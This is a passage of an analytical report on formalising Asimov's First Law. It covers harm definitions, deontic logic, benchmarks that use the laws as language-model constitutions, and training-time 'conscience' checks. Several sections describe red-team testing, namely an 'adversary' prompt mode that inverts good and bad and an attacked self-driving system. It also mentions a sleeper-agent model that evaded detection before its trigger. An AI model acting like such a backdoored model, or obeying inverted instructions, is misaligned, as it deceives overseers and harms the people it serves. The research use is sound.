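Exact definitions would not help if the laws themselves are wrong, as the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics* in 2005. Her main example is Andrew, the robot hero of Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Bullies order Andrew to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey and overrides the Third, and the First Law forbids him to defend himself if this might hurt the bullies. The result seems wrong even though no word in the laws is unclear here.

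Anderson argues first that a robot like Andrew would have moral standing, meaning that others would have to take its interests into account. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, the ability to want what one claims a right to, and the ability to act morally. Andrew passes most or all of them in the story. It would be very hard to tell whether a real robot did, because a sceptic could always reply that someone had programmed it to behave that way.

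Her other argument applies even if robots have no moral standing. Kant held that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, so cruelty to animals is wrong even if animals have no rights. Anderson applies this to robots that resemble people, and notes that the bullies then insult the man who rescues Andrew. The argument depends on whether mistreating robots makes people crueller, which a scene in a story cannot establish. It is also weaker for a robot that looks and acts like a forklift. Anderson accepts that people might use such machines for their own ends, but she objects to laws that let people mistreat them, and thinks Asimov agreed. A later version of the paper, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), repeats the claim that he rejected the laws in "The Bicentennial Man".

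Unlike Clarke, Anderson thinks machines can follow ethical principles, and could do so more consistently than people, who get carried away by their emotions. Her objection therefore gives a hospital's overseers a reason to choose a different code, which the method of Bringsjord and colleagues lets them do, but it does not show that a code cannot be expressed in symbols.

The First Law also has moral critics. An article in The Conversation, published 75 years after "Runaround", considers care robots for older people. Someone over 65 may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring. If this person set out on a steep walk, Bremner's robot would step into their path. A robot that let them go would respect their choice, but if they fell, it would have allowed harm through inaction.

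One could answer that a minor injury does not count as "harm" if a competent adult freely risked it. But then the definition of harm has to include a judgement about how much risk people are entitled to take, so the moral objection and the otherwise separate objection about vagueness overlap here.

### A counterfactual definition of harm

Attempts to define harm exactly show how much a definition needs. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the account that philosophers most widely accept: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. To make "without it" precise, they compare the action with a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. If the agent does a and the outcome is y, the harm is:

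h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have had. P(y\* | a, y) is the probability of y\* given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so that cases where the person would have been worse off do not cancel the harm. Estimating the probability requires a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

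Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With no treatment as the default, and assuming that each treatment works equally often on patients who would have recovered anyway, 100 patients divide as follows:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
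| Would have recovered untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Each treatment saves 80 patients. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. When a patient dies after treatment 2, the chance that they would have recovered untreated is 10 out of 20, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway.

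Expected benefit, calculated in the same way from the patients who gain, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here that gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so a robot that compared only survival rates would be indifferent between them, whereas doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a weight, from the expected utility. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The First Law has no such weight, and on a strict reading it would rule out treatment 2 even if the treatment saved far more lives, because it would kill some patients who would otherwise have recovered.

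### Choosing the default

The definition depends heavily on the default action. If the robot performs the default, the two utilities are the same and the harm is zero. With "do nothing" as the default, a robot that watches someone drown causes no harm. Richens and colleagues notice a related ambiguity in a law that Asimov added later, which forbids robots to let humanity come to harm by inaction. It could refer to causing harm by inaction or just to failing to benefit people. If the default were "rescue the person", letting the person drown would count as harm. But someone would first have to decide that robots ought to rescue people, and the First Law was supposed to supply that duty.

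Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, raise a different problem. Suppose that a doctor prescribes a drug according to the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues therefore replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

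1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether an action caused an injury, one may hold some of the actual facts fixed while supposing that the action did not happen.

They apply this to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and Bob suffers a mild injury. Suppose Bob's utility is 0.5 with this injury, 0 if the cars collide, and 1 if he is unhurt. Steering into the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, so it was not a harm under the counterfactual definition. The causal test holds fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary car. If it had not hit the fence either,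 Bob would have been unhurt, so steering into the fence caused the injury. With a default utility of 1, the car therefore harmed Bob.

Beckers and colleagues call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been worse. By this standard, the manufacturer can say the harm to Bob was not strict, and so was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The definition clarifies what the two sides disagree about but does not resolve the dispute.

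The default utility also varies with custom. Someone who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and offer no general method for choosing the default. The Three Laws don't specify it either, so a robot's designers would have to make these decisions too.

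Later work has extended the counterfactual definition of harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies it to software that advises experts, where harm occurs if an expert who would have been right without the system is wrong with it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI's own internal model of causes. This recalls the problem raised in *The Naked Sun*, that a robot can cause harm without knowing it.

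The problem is that pairwise comparisons can go round in a circle, as *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows with treatments for tuberculosis. A simpler illustration has three drugs and three equally large groups of patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | best | middle | worst |
| Group 2 | worst | best | middle |
| Group 3 | middle | worst | best |

If harm is measured by the share of patients who would have done better on the other drug, A is less harmful than B, because two groups do better on A. By the same measure, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. A robot that looked for the least harmful drug would find none, just as Bremner's decision module selected no task when its comparisons were circular. Comparing each drug with a single fixed default avoids the circularity, but makes the choice of default matter even more.

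One can therefore define harm mathematically, but each definition needs a scale of well-being, a causal model and a default, which people have to supply.

### Whether ethics can be codified

Some philosophers think no amount of such work would be enough. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. However carefully someone drafts the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, even to the person who wrote them. Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), stressed that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. If all moral reasons work like this, no fixed list of features will pick out the injuries a robot ought to prevent.

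Horty, whose theory of the agent's ought underlies MADL, answered Dancy in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that defeasible rules already behave as Dancy describes. "Return what you borrow" can be a rule that another rule switches off when the lender is a thief. The example shows that rules have exceptions, which does not mean that there are no rules.

McDowell could reply that the exceptions never end. The strongest answer is in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), where Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They could not do this unless the cases had some pattern in common.

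This answer seems right, but a pattern that people can learn may still be too complicated for them to write down. A neural network might learn it from examples without anyone stating it. This suggests leaving the laws in English and letting a trained model interpret them.

### The Three Laws as a prompt

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that "one cannot simply feed A3 to a robot", where A3 stands for Asimov's three laws. In 2009 roboticists said much the same about the laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Now anyone can paste the laws into the prompt of a language model that controls a robot.

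Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested how well this works. They call a set of rules in a prompt a constitution. Their ASIMOV benchmark presents an instruction and a situation, sometimes with an image. In one case, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and could leave it without warning signs. Some situations come from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. For others, an image generator added a hazard to a picture of an ordinary home or office.

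The model has to decide whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human raters' judgements, and guessing gives about 50%. The researchers also ran an "adversary" mode, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used a similar method with science fiction. They used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 films, novels and other works, and to write alternatives to each. Three people labelled the answers to 51 questions, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

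The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model several generations behind today's. The last row shows the generated constitution with the best average on each benchmark.

| Constitution | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
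| Best generated | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

In normal mode, the Three Laws improved the ASIMOV score by only 1.5 points. The gain on science fiction was larger, from 150 correct answers to 172 out of 189. Part of it may come from the change of question, since it is usually easier to judge whether an answer breaks a rule than whether it is desirable. The model may also have remembered the stories, which include "Runaround" itself. (The decisions that the fictional robots and AIs actually made matched the raters' judgements only 21.2% of the time.)

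On the hospital injuries alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6% to 92.0%. This part had only 163 human labels, so these differences amount to a few answers. The best generated constitution beat the laws with both models, scoring 94.7% and 93.2% respectively.

### Specific and general rules

To generate a constitution, a model is given a dangerous situation and writes a rule that would prevent it, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Further steps combine thousands of such rules and remove overlaps. The two constitutions in the last row of the table each run to about 300,000 characters, compared with 370 for the Three Laws. The extra length helped little in normal mode but a great deal in adversary mode.

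A likely explanation is that specific rules leave less to interpret. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area. A model can apply that rule without any idea of good and bad, but deciding what counts as "harm" requires judgement, which the adversary prompt corrupts. The same 370-character text of Asimov's laws produced 85.1% agreement with the raters in one mode and 65.1% in the other, so the robot's behaviour depends on the model interpreting the laws as well as on their wording.

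The amended laws also support this view. On a strict reading, the First Law might prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amending procedure has a language model come up with problems like this one and rewrite the rule to deal with them. For surgery, the rewritten law requires the robot to minimise harm. On the science fiction questions, a single round of amendment cut the number of errors from 17 to 8 in normal mode, but raised it from 55 to 104 in adversary mode. On the ASIMOV benchmark, it lowered both scores. "Minimise harm" probably requires more judgement than "may not injure", which helps only if the model's judgement is good.

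In a live demonstration, a model made some odd judgements when the researchers held objects up to a camera and asked whether its constitution allowed an instruction. It correctly refused to let someone cut a hand with a knife and allowed them to cut a banana. On another occasion it refused the banana, which it classified as fragile. It also refused to let someone cut an egg, because the constitution protected living things. The researchers don't count the egg as a mistake, since people disagree about it. They conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one.

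They also tested whether a second model could catch dangerous commands from a self-driving system corrupted by an attack. With Asimov's laws, including the later law about humanity, as its constitution, the model judged five of seven situations correctly. After five rounds of amendments, it judged all seven correctly. But it also got all seven right with no constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real.

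### The Three Laws as a conscience

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the laws during training. The study addresses a known problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad task, such as hacking code, can make it behave unethically in unrelated conversations. Kolář trained a small model on such a task and added a "conscience" step, in which a frozen copy of the model reviews each response using a question based on the Three Laws. If the copy classifies a response as unethical, it generates an ethical alternative, and the training steers the model being trained towards the alternative and away from the original.

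A larger model scored the answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment, out of 100. Over five runs, the average was 91 with the conscience step and 85 without it. Constitutional AI, an established method in which a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles, scored 87. The model learned the hacking task equally well with or without the conscience step, which made training about 3% longer.

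Kolář then replaced the Three Laws with other questions, including what a law-abiding, reasonable person would do and "what would Jesus do?". The choice of question made a negligible difference. This suggests that the content of the laws mattered little, and that they simply prompted the model to use an understanding of right and wrong that it already had.

The method depends on the model's judgement being sound and available. It failed to detect a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, before the trigger activated the bad behaviour. After that, the conscience step detected the behaviour and corrected it.

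AI companies rely on judgement as well as rules. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets firm boundaries but leaves much else to the model's judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around values, arguing that instructions cannot cover every situation.

### A score is not a proof

Logicists reply that a benchmark score guarantees nothing about the next case. A model that gets 1.5% of such questions wrong still has about a 6% chance of answering all 189 correctly. If it made a thousand similar decisions a day in a hospital, it would make about 15 mistakes. That estimate assumes that the hospital's cases resemble the benchmark, which excluded every answer the raters disagreed about. The results in adversary mode show how far a score can fall when only the prompt changes.

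Bringsjord and colleagues would ask for a proof instead. But one of its premises has to state what injures whom, and a robot on a hospital ward would need such premises for situations that nobody listed in advance. A language model could supply them, and a theorem prover could derive the robot's duties from them and the First Law formula. The proof would guarantee only that the duties follow from the premises. If the model labelled life-saving surgery as an injury, the prover would correctly derive a duty to prevent it.

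## Whether the proposed formula says what the First Law says

Even if a hospital's overseers agree on what counts as an injury, so that every premise of the form Injurious(p, y) is right, the First Law formula often gives robots stronger duties than Asimov's sentence does. Some of these duties are impossible to fulfil.

Showing this takes two more symbols. □p means that p is settled, so it is true whatever anyone now chooses. ◇p means that p is still possible. ◇[x] p therefore means that x is able to see to it that p, because at least one of x's choices guarantees p. The arguments below rely on five principles of Horty's logic:

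| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ought implies can | ⊙x p → ◇[x] p | If x ought to see to it that p, x is able to |
| Side effects | □([x] p → [x] q) → (⊙x p → ⊙x q) | If every choice of x's that guarantees p also guarantees q, a duty to see to p brings a duty to see to q |
| Settled matters | □p → ⊙x p | Whatever is settled counts as obligatory |
| Independence | (◇[x] p ∧ ◇[y] q) → ◇([x] p ∧ [y] q) | If two different agents are each able to see to something, they can both do so at once |
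| No conflict | ¬(⊙x p ∧ ⊙x ¬p) | Nobody has two contradictory duties |

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) includes the first four principles among its axioms and shows that these hold under Horty's dominance test. "No conflict" follows from the axioms. The arguments that apply the principles to the First Law formula are this report's own unless a source is named.

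### Injuring and allowing

Let p be some injury to a human. A robot's choice can relate to it in several ways:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [x] p | x's choice guarantees the injury |
| ¬[x] p | x's choice does not guarantee the injury |
| [x] ¬p | x's choice rules the injury out |
| ¬[x] ¬p | x's choice leaves the injury possible |

"A robot may not injure a human being" asks only for ¬[x] p. The First Law formula asks for [x] ¬p in every case, because ⊙x ¬p is a duty to see to it that the injury does not happen. The two come apart when something other than the robot can also cause the harm. Suppose that H1's ventilator has no battery and that the mains power might fail:

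| R1's choice | The power stays on | The power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ventilator alone | H1 keeps breathing | H1 stops breathing |
| Switch it off | H1 stops breathing | H1 stops breathing |

If R1 leaves the ventilator alone and the power fails, R1 has not injured anyone. But under the formula, R1 has a duty to see to it that H1 does not stop breathing, and neither row guarantees that.

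The formula includes the weaker duty. A choice that rules out an injury does not guarantee it, so by the side-effects principle ⊙x ¬p implies ⊙x ¬[x] p. The reverse does not hold, as the ventilator example shows. The symbols can express the distinction between ensuring an outcome and admitting it, although, according to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), work on deontic stit logic never discusses it.

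The other half of the law forbids a robot to allow harm "through inaction". People normally say that someone allowed an injury only if it happened and that person could have prevented it, which is p ∧ ◇[x] ¬p. With this condition, the law splits into two clauses. Both begin with the same quantifiers as before and apply to any robot x and any human y:

- **Injury clause:** Injurious(p, y) → ⊙x ¬[x] p
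- **Inaction clause:** (Injurious(p, y) ∧ ◇[x] ¬p) → ⊙x ¬p

In the injury clause, [x] has to be the deliberative version of "sees to it". Otherwise a robot would "see to" every injury that nobody can now prevent, and would break the First Law whatever it did.

Stit logic has no special category for inaction, since standing still is one choice among others. *A Logical Analysis of Instrumentality Judgments* (2022) explains that in Belnap's theory, an agent who refrains from one action must be performing another. A robot that polishes the floor while a patient falls is therefore in the same position as one that stands and watches. This suits Asimov's law, which excuses neither. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) instead represents an omission as ¬Does(a, b), "agent a does not do b". An omission can then be a cause, as in Causes(¬Does(R1, deliver), pain). This is closer to Asimov's wording,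 but it requires accepting that failing to act can cause something, which philosophers dispute.

The inaction clause also unexpectedly covers some harmful actions. In McNamara's example of the bullet and the gust of wind, the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit, so a robot that fired the gun would not break the injury clause. It would break the inaction clause, which is meant for robots that stand by, because it could have ruled out the state of affairs "H1 is hit by R1's bullet" by not firing.

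### Injuries that no robot can prevent

The original formula has no ability condition, and combining it with "ought implies can" quickly leads to trouble. Let q be "an earthquake injures H1", and suppose that R1 can do nothing about it:

1. An earthquake that injures H1 is injurious to H1.
2. By the First Law formula, ⊙R1 ¬q.
3. Since ought implies can, ◇[R1] ¬q, so R1 is able to prevent the injury.
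4. But R1 is not able to prevent it.

One unpreventable earthquake therefore makes the theory inconsistent, so, as with Chisholm's paradox, requiring a proof of permissibility would no longer rule anything out. Even without step 4, the formula implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human, so a robot in a London hospital can prevent a broken leg in Tokyo. This is absurd, because a moral law should not imply anything about what robots can do.

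Nor does the contradiction depend on natural disasters. The hospital example of Bringsjord and colleagues is enough:

1. Ending life support is injurious to H1, and R2 is a robot, so the formula yields ⊙R2 ¬term.
2. Since ought implies can, R2 is able to see to it that life support continues.
3. In the example, R1 is able to see to it that life support ends.
4. By independence, both could do so at once, and life support would both end and continue.

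So if one robot has the power to harm a patient, no other robot can have the power to guarantee that patient's safety. But the formula requires every robot to have the power to guarantee it. The formula and the example come from the same paper, but no consistent theory can contain both if the "ought" is Horty's.

One possible reply is that "can" has several meanings. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten versions of the principle from the philosophical literature. Three of them suggest different conditions that one might add to the formula:

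| Meaning of "can" | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The injury might not happen | ◇¬p | Too weak: R1 still has a duty to prevent an earthquake that might or might not come |
| The robot is able to prevent it | ◇[x] ¬p | R1 has no duty to prevent the earthquake, but must catch a falling patient if it can |
| The robot controls whether it happens | ◇[x] ¬p ∧ ◇[x] p | Too strong: R1 need not catch the patient unless it could also guarantee the fall |

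The middle row is the principle that Horty's logic obeys and also the condition already in the inaction clause. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) mentions a similar restriction for deontic logic in general, under which obligations concern only what an agent can control. For example, people may prefer the sun to shine without saying that it should.

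With the ability condition in place, the earthquake gives R1 no duty. The formula also gives the right result in the hospital example. R1 can keep H1's life support on, so it ought to. R2 cannot guarantee this, because R1 could switch the machine off, so R2 has no such duty. The same reasoning makes R2 alone responsible for delivering H2's medication on time. These are exactly the two duties in O\*, the code that guaranteed the best outcome, and they now follow from a general law instead of being written in by hand.

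The repair has a drawback, because "able" here means able to guarantee. Suppose that R1 could restart a patient's heart nine times out of ten. It cannot guarantee that the patient survives, so the inaction clause gives it no duty to prevent the death. One solution is to classify dying *untreated* as an injury in itself. R1 can guarantee that the patient does not die untreated, so it ought then to attempt the treatment. But the drafters would have to foresee such cases when they decide what is injurious. The other solution is to use a theory of obligation that includes probabilities, which Horty's does not.

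### Two people in danger

The inaction clause considers injuries one at a time. Suppose that a robot can reach either Ann or Ben, who are both about to fall, but not both of them. Let a be "Ann is injured" and b be "Ben is injured":

| The robot's choice | Ann | Ben | People safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Ann | safe | injured | 1 |
| Go to Ben | injured | safe | 1 |
| Stand still | injured | injured | 0 |

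The robot is able to prevent each injury, so the ability condition holds for both, and a contradiction follows:

1. By the inaction clause, ⊙x ¬a and ⊙x ¬b.
2. The only choice that keeps Ann safe also guarantees that Ben is injured. By the side-effects principle, the duty to protect Ann brings a duty to see to it that Ben is injured: ⊙x b.
3. But ⊙x ¬b and ⊙x b cannot both be true.

Horty's theory can handle the case if the duties come from the values of the outcomes. Suppose an outcome's value is the number of people who are safe. Going to Ann and going to Ben are then equally good, and both dominate standing still. Each of these two best choices saves somebody, so ⊙x(¬a ∨ ¬b) is true. The robot ought to see to it that at least one of them is safe, but it has no duty to save either one in particular, which seems right.

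This verdict does not require comparing Ann's injury with Ben's. In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, Bartha (2002) objects that Horty's theory gives each outcome a single value for everyone, and suggests allowing outcomes to rank differently according to different people's interests. If neither rescue counts as better than the other, neither dominates, but standing still is worse than either because it leaves one person worse off and nobody better off.

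The trouble therefore comes from treating each injury as enough by itself to settle what the robot ought to do. One could instead forbid a choice if another choice would prevent all the same injuries and at least one more. This would rule out standing still and allow either rescue. The robot would still need a ranking of injuries to put preventing a death ahead of preventing a bruise.

Even a single endangered person can produce the conflict. Winfield, Blum and Liu describe a robot and a human who are both near a hole in the ground. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give the robot four possible actions and rate the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

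| The robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The robot can prevent the human's fall only by bumping into them. If the fall and the collision both count as injuries, the inaction clause yields contradictory duties. Winfield and colleagues avoid this by scoring how dangerous each action is for the human. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, which here is the collision. They note that, to prevent a greater harm, this rule sometimes compromises the ban on injuring people.

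### The experiment with two endangered robots

Winfield and colleagues built this design with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A ran the ethical program, and other e-pucks stood in for humans. The arena was 220 by 180 centimetres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square, which only A could detect. Twice a second, A's program simulated about 30 possible actions and their effects over the next ten seconds. It favoured actions that moved A towards its own goal, and more strongly favoured those that moved A towards any robot in danger.

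When A was alone in the arena, it always avoided the hole. In every run with one stand-in heading for the hole, A left its course, got in the stand-in's way and made it turn aside. The researchers then did 33 runs with a second stand-in that also headed for the hole from the same distance.

A rescued at least one stand-in in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%, which corresponds to 3 runs with both rescued, 16 with one and 14 with neither. Gizmodo quotes a *New Scientist* report that also gives 14 runs in which both were lost. In a failed run that the paper describes in detail, the program gave neither stand-in priority, and A tried to rescue both at once until it was too late to reach either.

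The successes were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same places or times, so A's program sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other and set off towards that stand-in. If A rescued the first stand-in early enough, it could then rescue the other too. In a perfectly symmetrical setup, the program would have had no way to choose between them.

A's program contains no deontic logic, so it did not derive a contradiction. The logical repair, "Save at least one of them", is a consistent duty, but it leaves open which one to save, and the experiment shows that a robot that keeps reconsidering may save nobody. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the stand-ins, but decided not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This is reasonable if the rule would favour some kinds of people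 over others, but it is hard to think of an ethical theory on which losing both people is better than tossing a coin.

### Injuries that have already happened

The formula also has no way to represent time, although most of what a hospital robot does for patients concerns injuries they already have. Let t be "R1 treats H1's wound" and w be "H1 has a wound":

1. R1 ought to treat the wound: ⊙R1 t.
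2. Nobody can treat a wound that does not exist, so any choice that guarantees t also guarantees w. By the side-effects principle, ⊙R1 w: R1 ought to see to it that H1 has a wound.
3. A wound is injurious to H1, so by the First Law formula, ⊙R1 ¬w.
4. These two duties contradict each other.

This is a version of the Good Samaritan problem, named after the biblical parable. In the usual version, it ought to be that someone helps the man who was robbed, which implies that it ought to be that the man was robbed. Standard deontic logic has the same fault because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, it proves that Op implies Oq whenever logic alone proves that p implies q.

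The ability condition removes step 3, since R1 can no longer prevent a wound that H1 already has, but it does not remove ⊙R1 w, R1's duty to see to it that H1 is wounded. In Horty's logic, this duty would hold even without the treatment, because the wound is settled and whatever is settled counts as obligatory. No choice could violate the duty, so it is harmless to the reasoning. But the robots are supposed to explain their proofs to overseers in plain English, and "I ought to see to it that the patient is wounded" could worry an overseer. A deliberative ought avoids this because it applies only when p could still be false. Van Berkel and Lyon define it as ⊙x p ∧ ◇¬p.

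After both changes the theory is consistent, but it is silent about the wound. R1 cannot prevent w, so the inaction clause gives it no duty concerning w, even if it could easily close the wound within the hour. The reason is that one letter stands for the wound at every time. With times, there are two states of affairs:

| State of affairs | Can R1 prevent it at 8:00? | R1's duty under the inaction clause |
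|---|---|---|
| H1 has a wound at 8:00 | No, it is settled | None |
| H1 has a wound at 9:00 | Yes, by treating it now | To see to it that this is not so |

Treating the wound at 8:00 implies that there is a wound at 8:00, but not that there is one at 9:00, so the contradiction does not return. Specifying times also separates two kinds of action that "see to it that there is no wound" does not distinguish. Von Wright called them suppressing a state, or keeping it from arising, as when a robot catches a falling patient, and destroying a state that already exists, as when a robot heals a wound.

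Logics with the necessary features exist. Murakami's axioms for Horty's ought concern a single moment, but van Berkel and Lyon added operators for "it will always be the case that" and "it has always been the case that" in 2019. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines obligation with time that advances in steps, which would suit a robot that makes a decision every half second.

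Once times are added, R1 could indefinitely postpone a duty to heal H1 "at some time", and Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that every obligation to act should have a deadline. Prevention also usually takes several steps. At the start of a run, robot A could not have saved both stand-ins by any single movement, but it may have been able to save them by a series of movements. A condition that covers only the robot's present choice would therefore excuse it too easily.

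Horty therefore also defined oughts for strategies, which are plans covering a series of choices. Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate a puzzle about these oughts with Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees to do it, he will never write the review. In Horty's version, agreeing and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing without writing it is worth 0. The professor ought to agree if we consider what he could do, but he ought to decline if we consider what he will do. The First Law does not settle the similar question of whether a robot should start a rescue when its battery may run out halfway through.

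Specifying times does not remove every problem of the Good Samaritan type, because the harm and the duty sometimes occur at the same time. Suppose that R1 ought to give H1 an injection gently. Giving it gently implies giving it, so R1 ought to give the injection. If a needle prick counts as an injury, R1 also ought not to give it. Pigozzi and van der Torre also warn that time can distract from the key point of contrary-to-duty examples.

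### What a defender of the formula can answer

The best defence is that Bringsjord and colleagues never presented the formula as a finished translation, and they described the laws themselves as "surprisingly subtle". The purpose of the footnote was to explain why the paper did not formalise the laws, and for that purpose the formula only has to have roughly the right shape. The repairs keep that shape. If pₜ means that p is the case at time t, the inaction clause becomes:

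∀x∀y∀p∀t((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → ((Injurious(pₜ, y) ∧ ◇[x] ¬pₜ) → ⊙x ¬pₜ))

This formula has all the quantifiers of the original and one more, so the faults give no reason to think that the law needs less expressive power than the footnote claimed.

The contradictions above do show that quantifiers are not enough. Each involves particular robots, people and injuries, so it would arise just as easily in a logic without variables. A hospital that replaced the formula with a finite list of duties would have the same problems if the list required R1 to prevent things it could not prevent, or to save both Ann and Ben. Adding quantifiers to the list would only repeat the mistake for every robot.

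A defender can also point out that the paper's general conditions allow for ties and conflicts between actions, though the formula does not. The calculus in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, by the same authors, already gives each obligation a time and a condition, and the condition could be that the robot is able to prevent the harm. When two rules conflict, the stronger could override the weaker, as in defeasible deontic logic, though somebody would still have to rank the injuries. Lyon and van Berkel show how their proof procedure can check whether an agent in a given situation can fulfil all its duties together, so overseers could look for conflicts in cases like Ann and Ben before putting a robot to work.

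A bolder defence would accept that robots sometimes have duties they cannot fulfil. Some philosophers hold this view about people. According to van Berkel and Lyon, E. J. Lemmon questioned even the principle that duties must be consistent, because he held that there are real moral dilemmas. On this view, the robot does wrong whichever person it saves. But this defence means giving up Horty's operator, because "ought implies can" and "no conflict" are built into it. The formula would then need a different account of what ⊙ means, and the proofs about the hospital would need to be rechecked.

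## Whether an obligation must quantify over agents

The repaired First Law formula still begins with "for every x" and uses x as the subscript of ⊙. The usual multi-agent logics, including van Berkel and Lyon's, do not allow this, because their subscripts are always names from a fixed list. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) has a more detailed operator, which expresses one agent's duty towards another, but it also fixes a finite set of agents at the start. Much of deontic logic leaves out agents altogether, as Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021) remark in the preface to the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

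Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a more expressive logic partly because the First Law contains quantifiers. An engineer might reply that a list of names would work just as well as quantifiers.

### Replacing the law with a list

Suppose a hospital has 3 robots, 50 patients and a list of 20 harms. The First Law then becomes 3 × 50 × 20 = 3,000 statements, such as "R1 ought to see to it that H1 is not burned". A short program could write them all. Each new patient adds 60 statements and each new robot adds 1,000. None contains a variable, so existing decision procedures for deontic stit logic apply to them.

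The same issue comes up in automated planning. Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig (2019), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*, note that a rule with k variables has up to nᵏ instances when there are n names, so the number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The First Law has only three variables, and the hospital has 73 names (3 robots, 50 patients and 20 harms), which gives 389,017 ways to fill the three places. Most of these are nonsense, such as those with a harm in the robot's place, and sorting the names by type leaves the 3,000.

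What the list lacks is the information that it is complete. The 3,000 statements do not imply that every robot has these duties unless R1, R2 and R3 are the only robots, and that is itself a claim about every robot:

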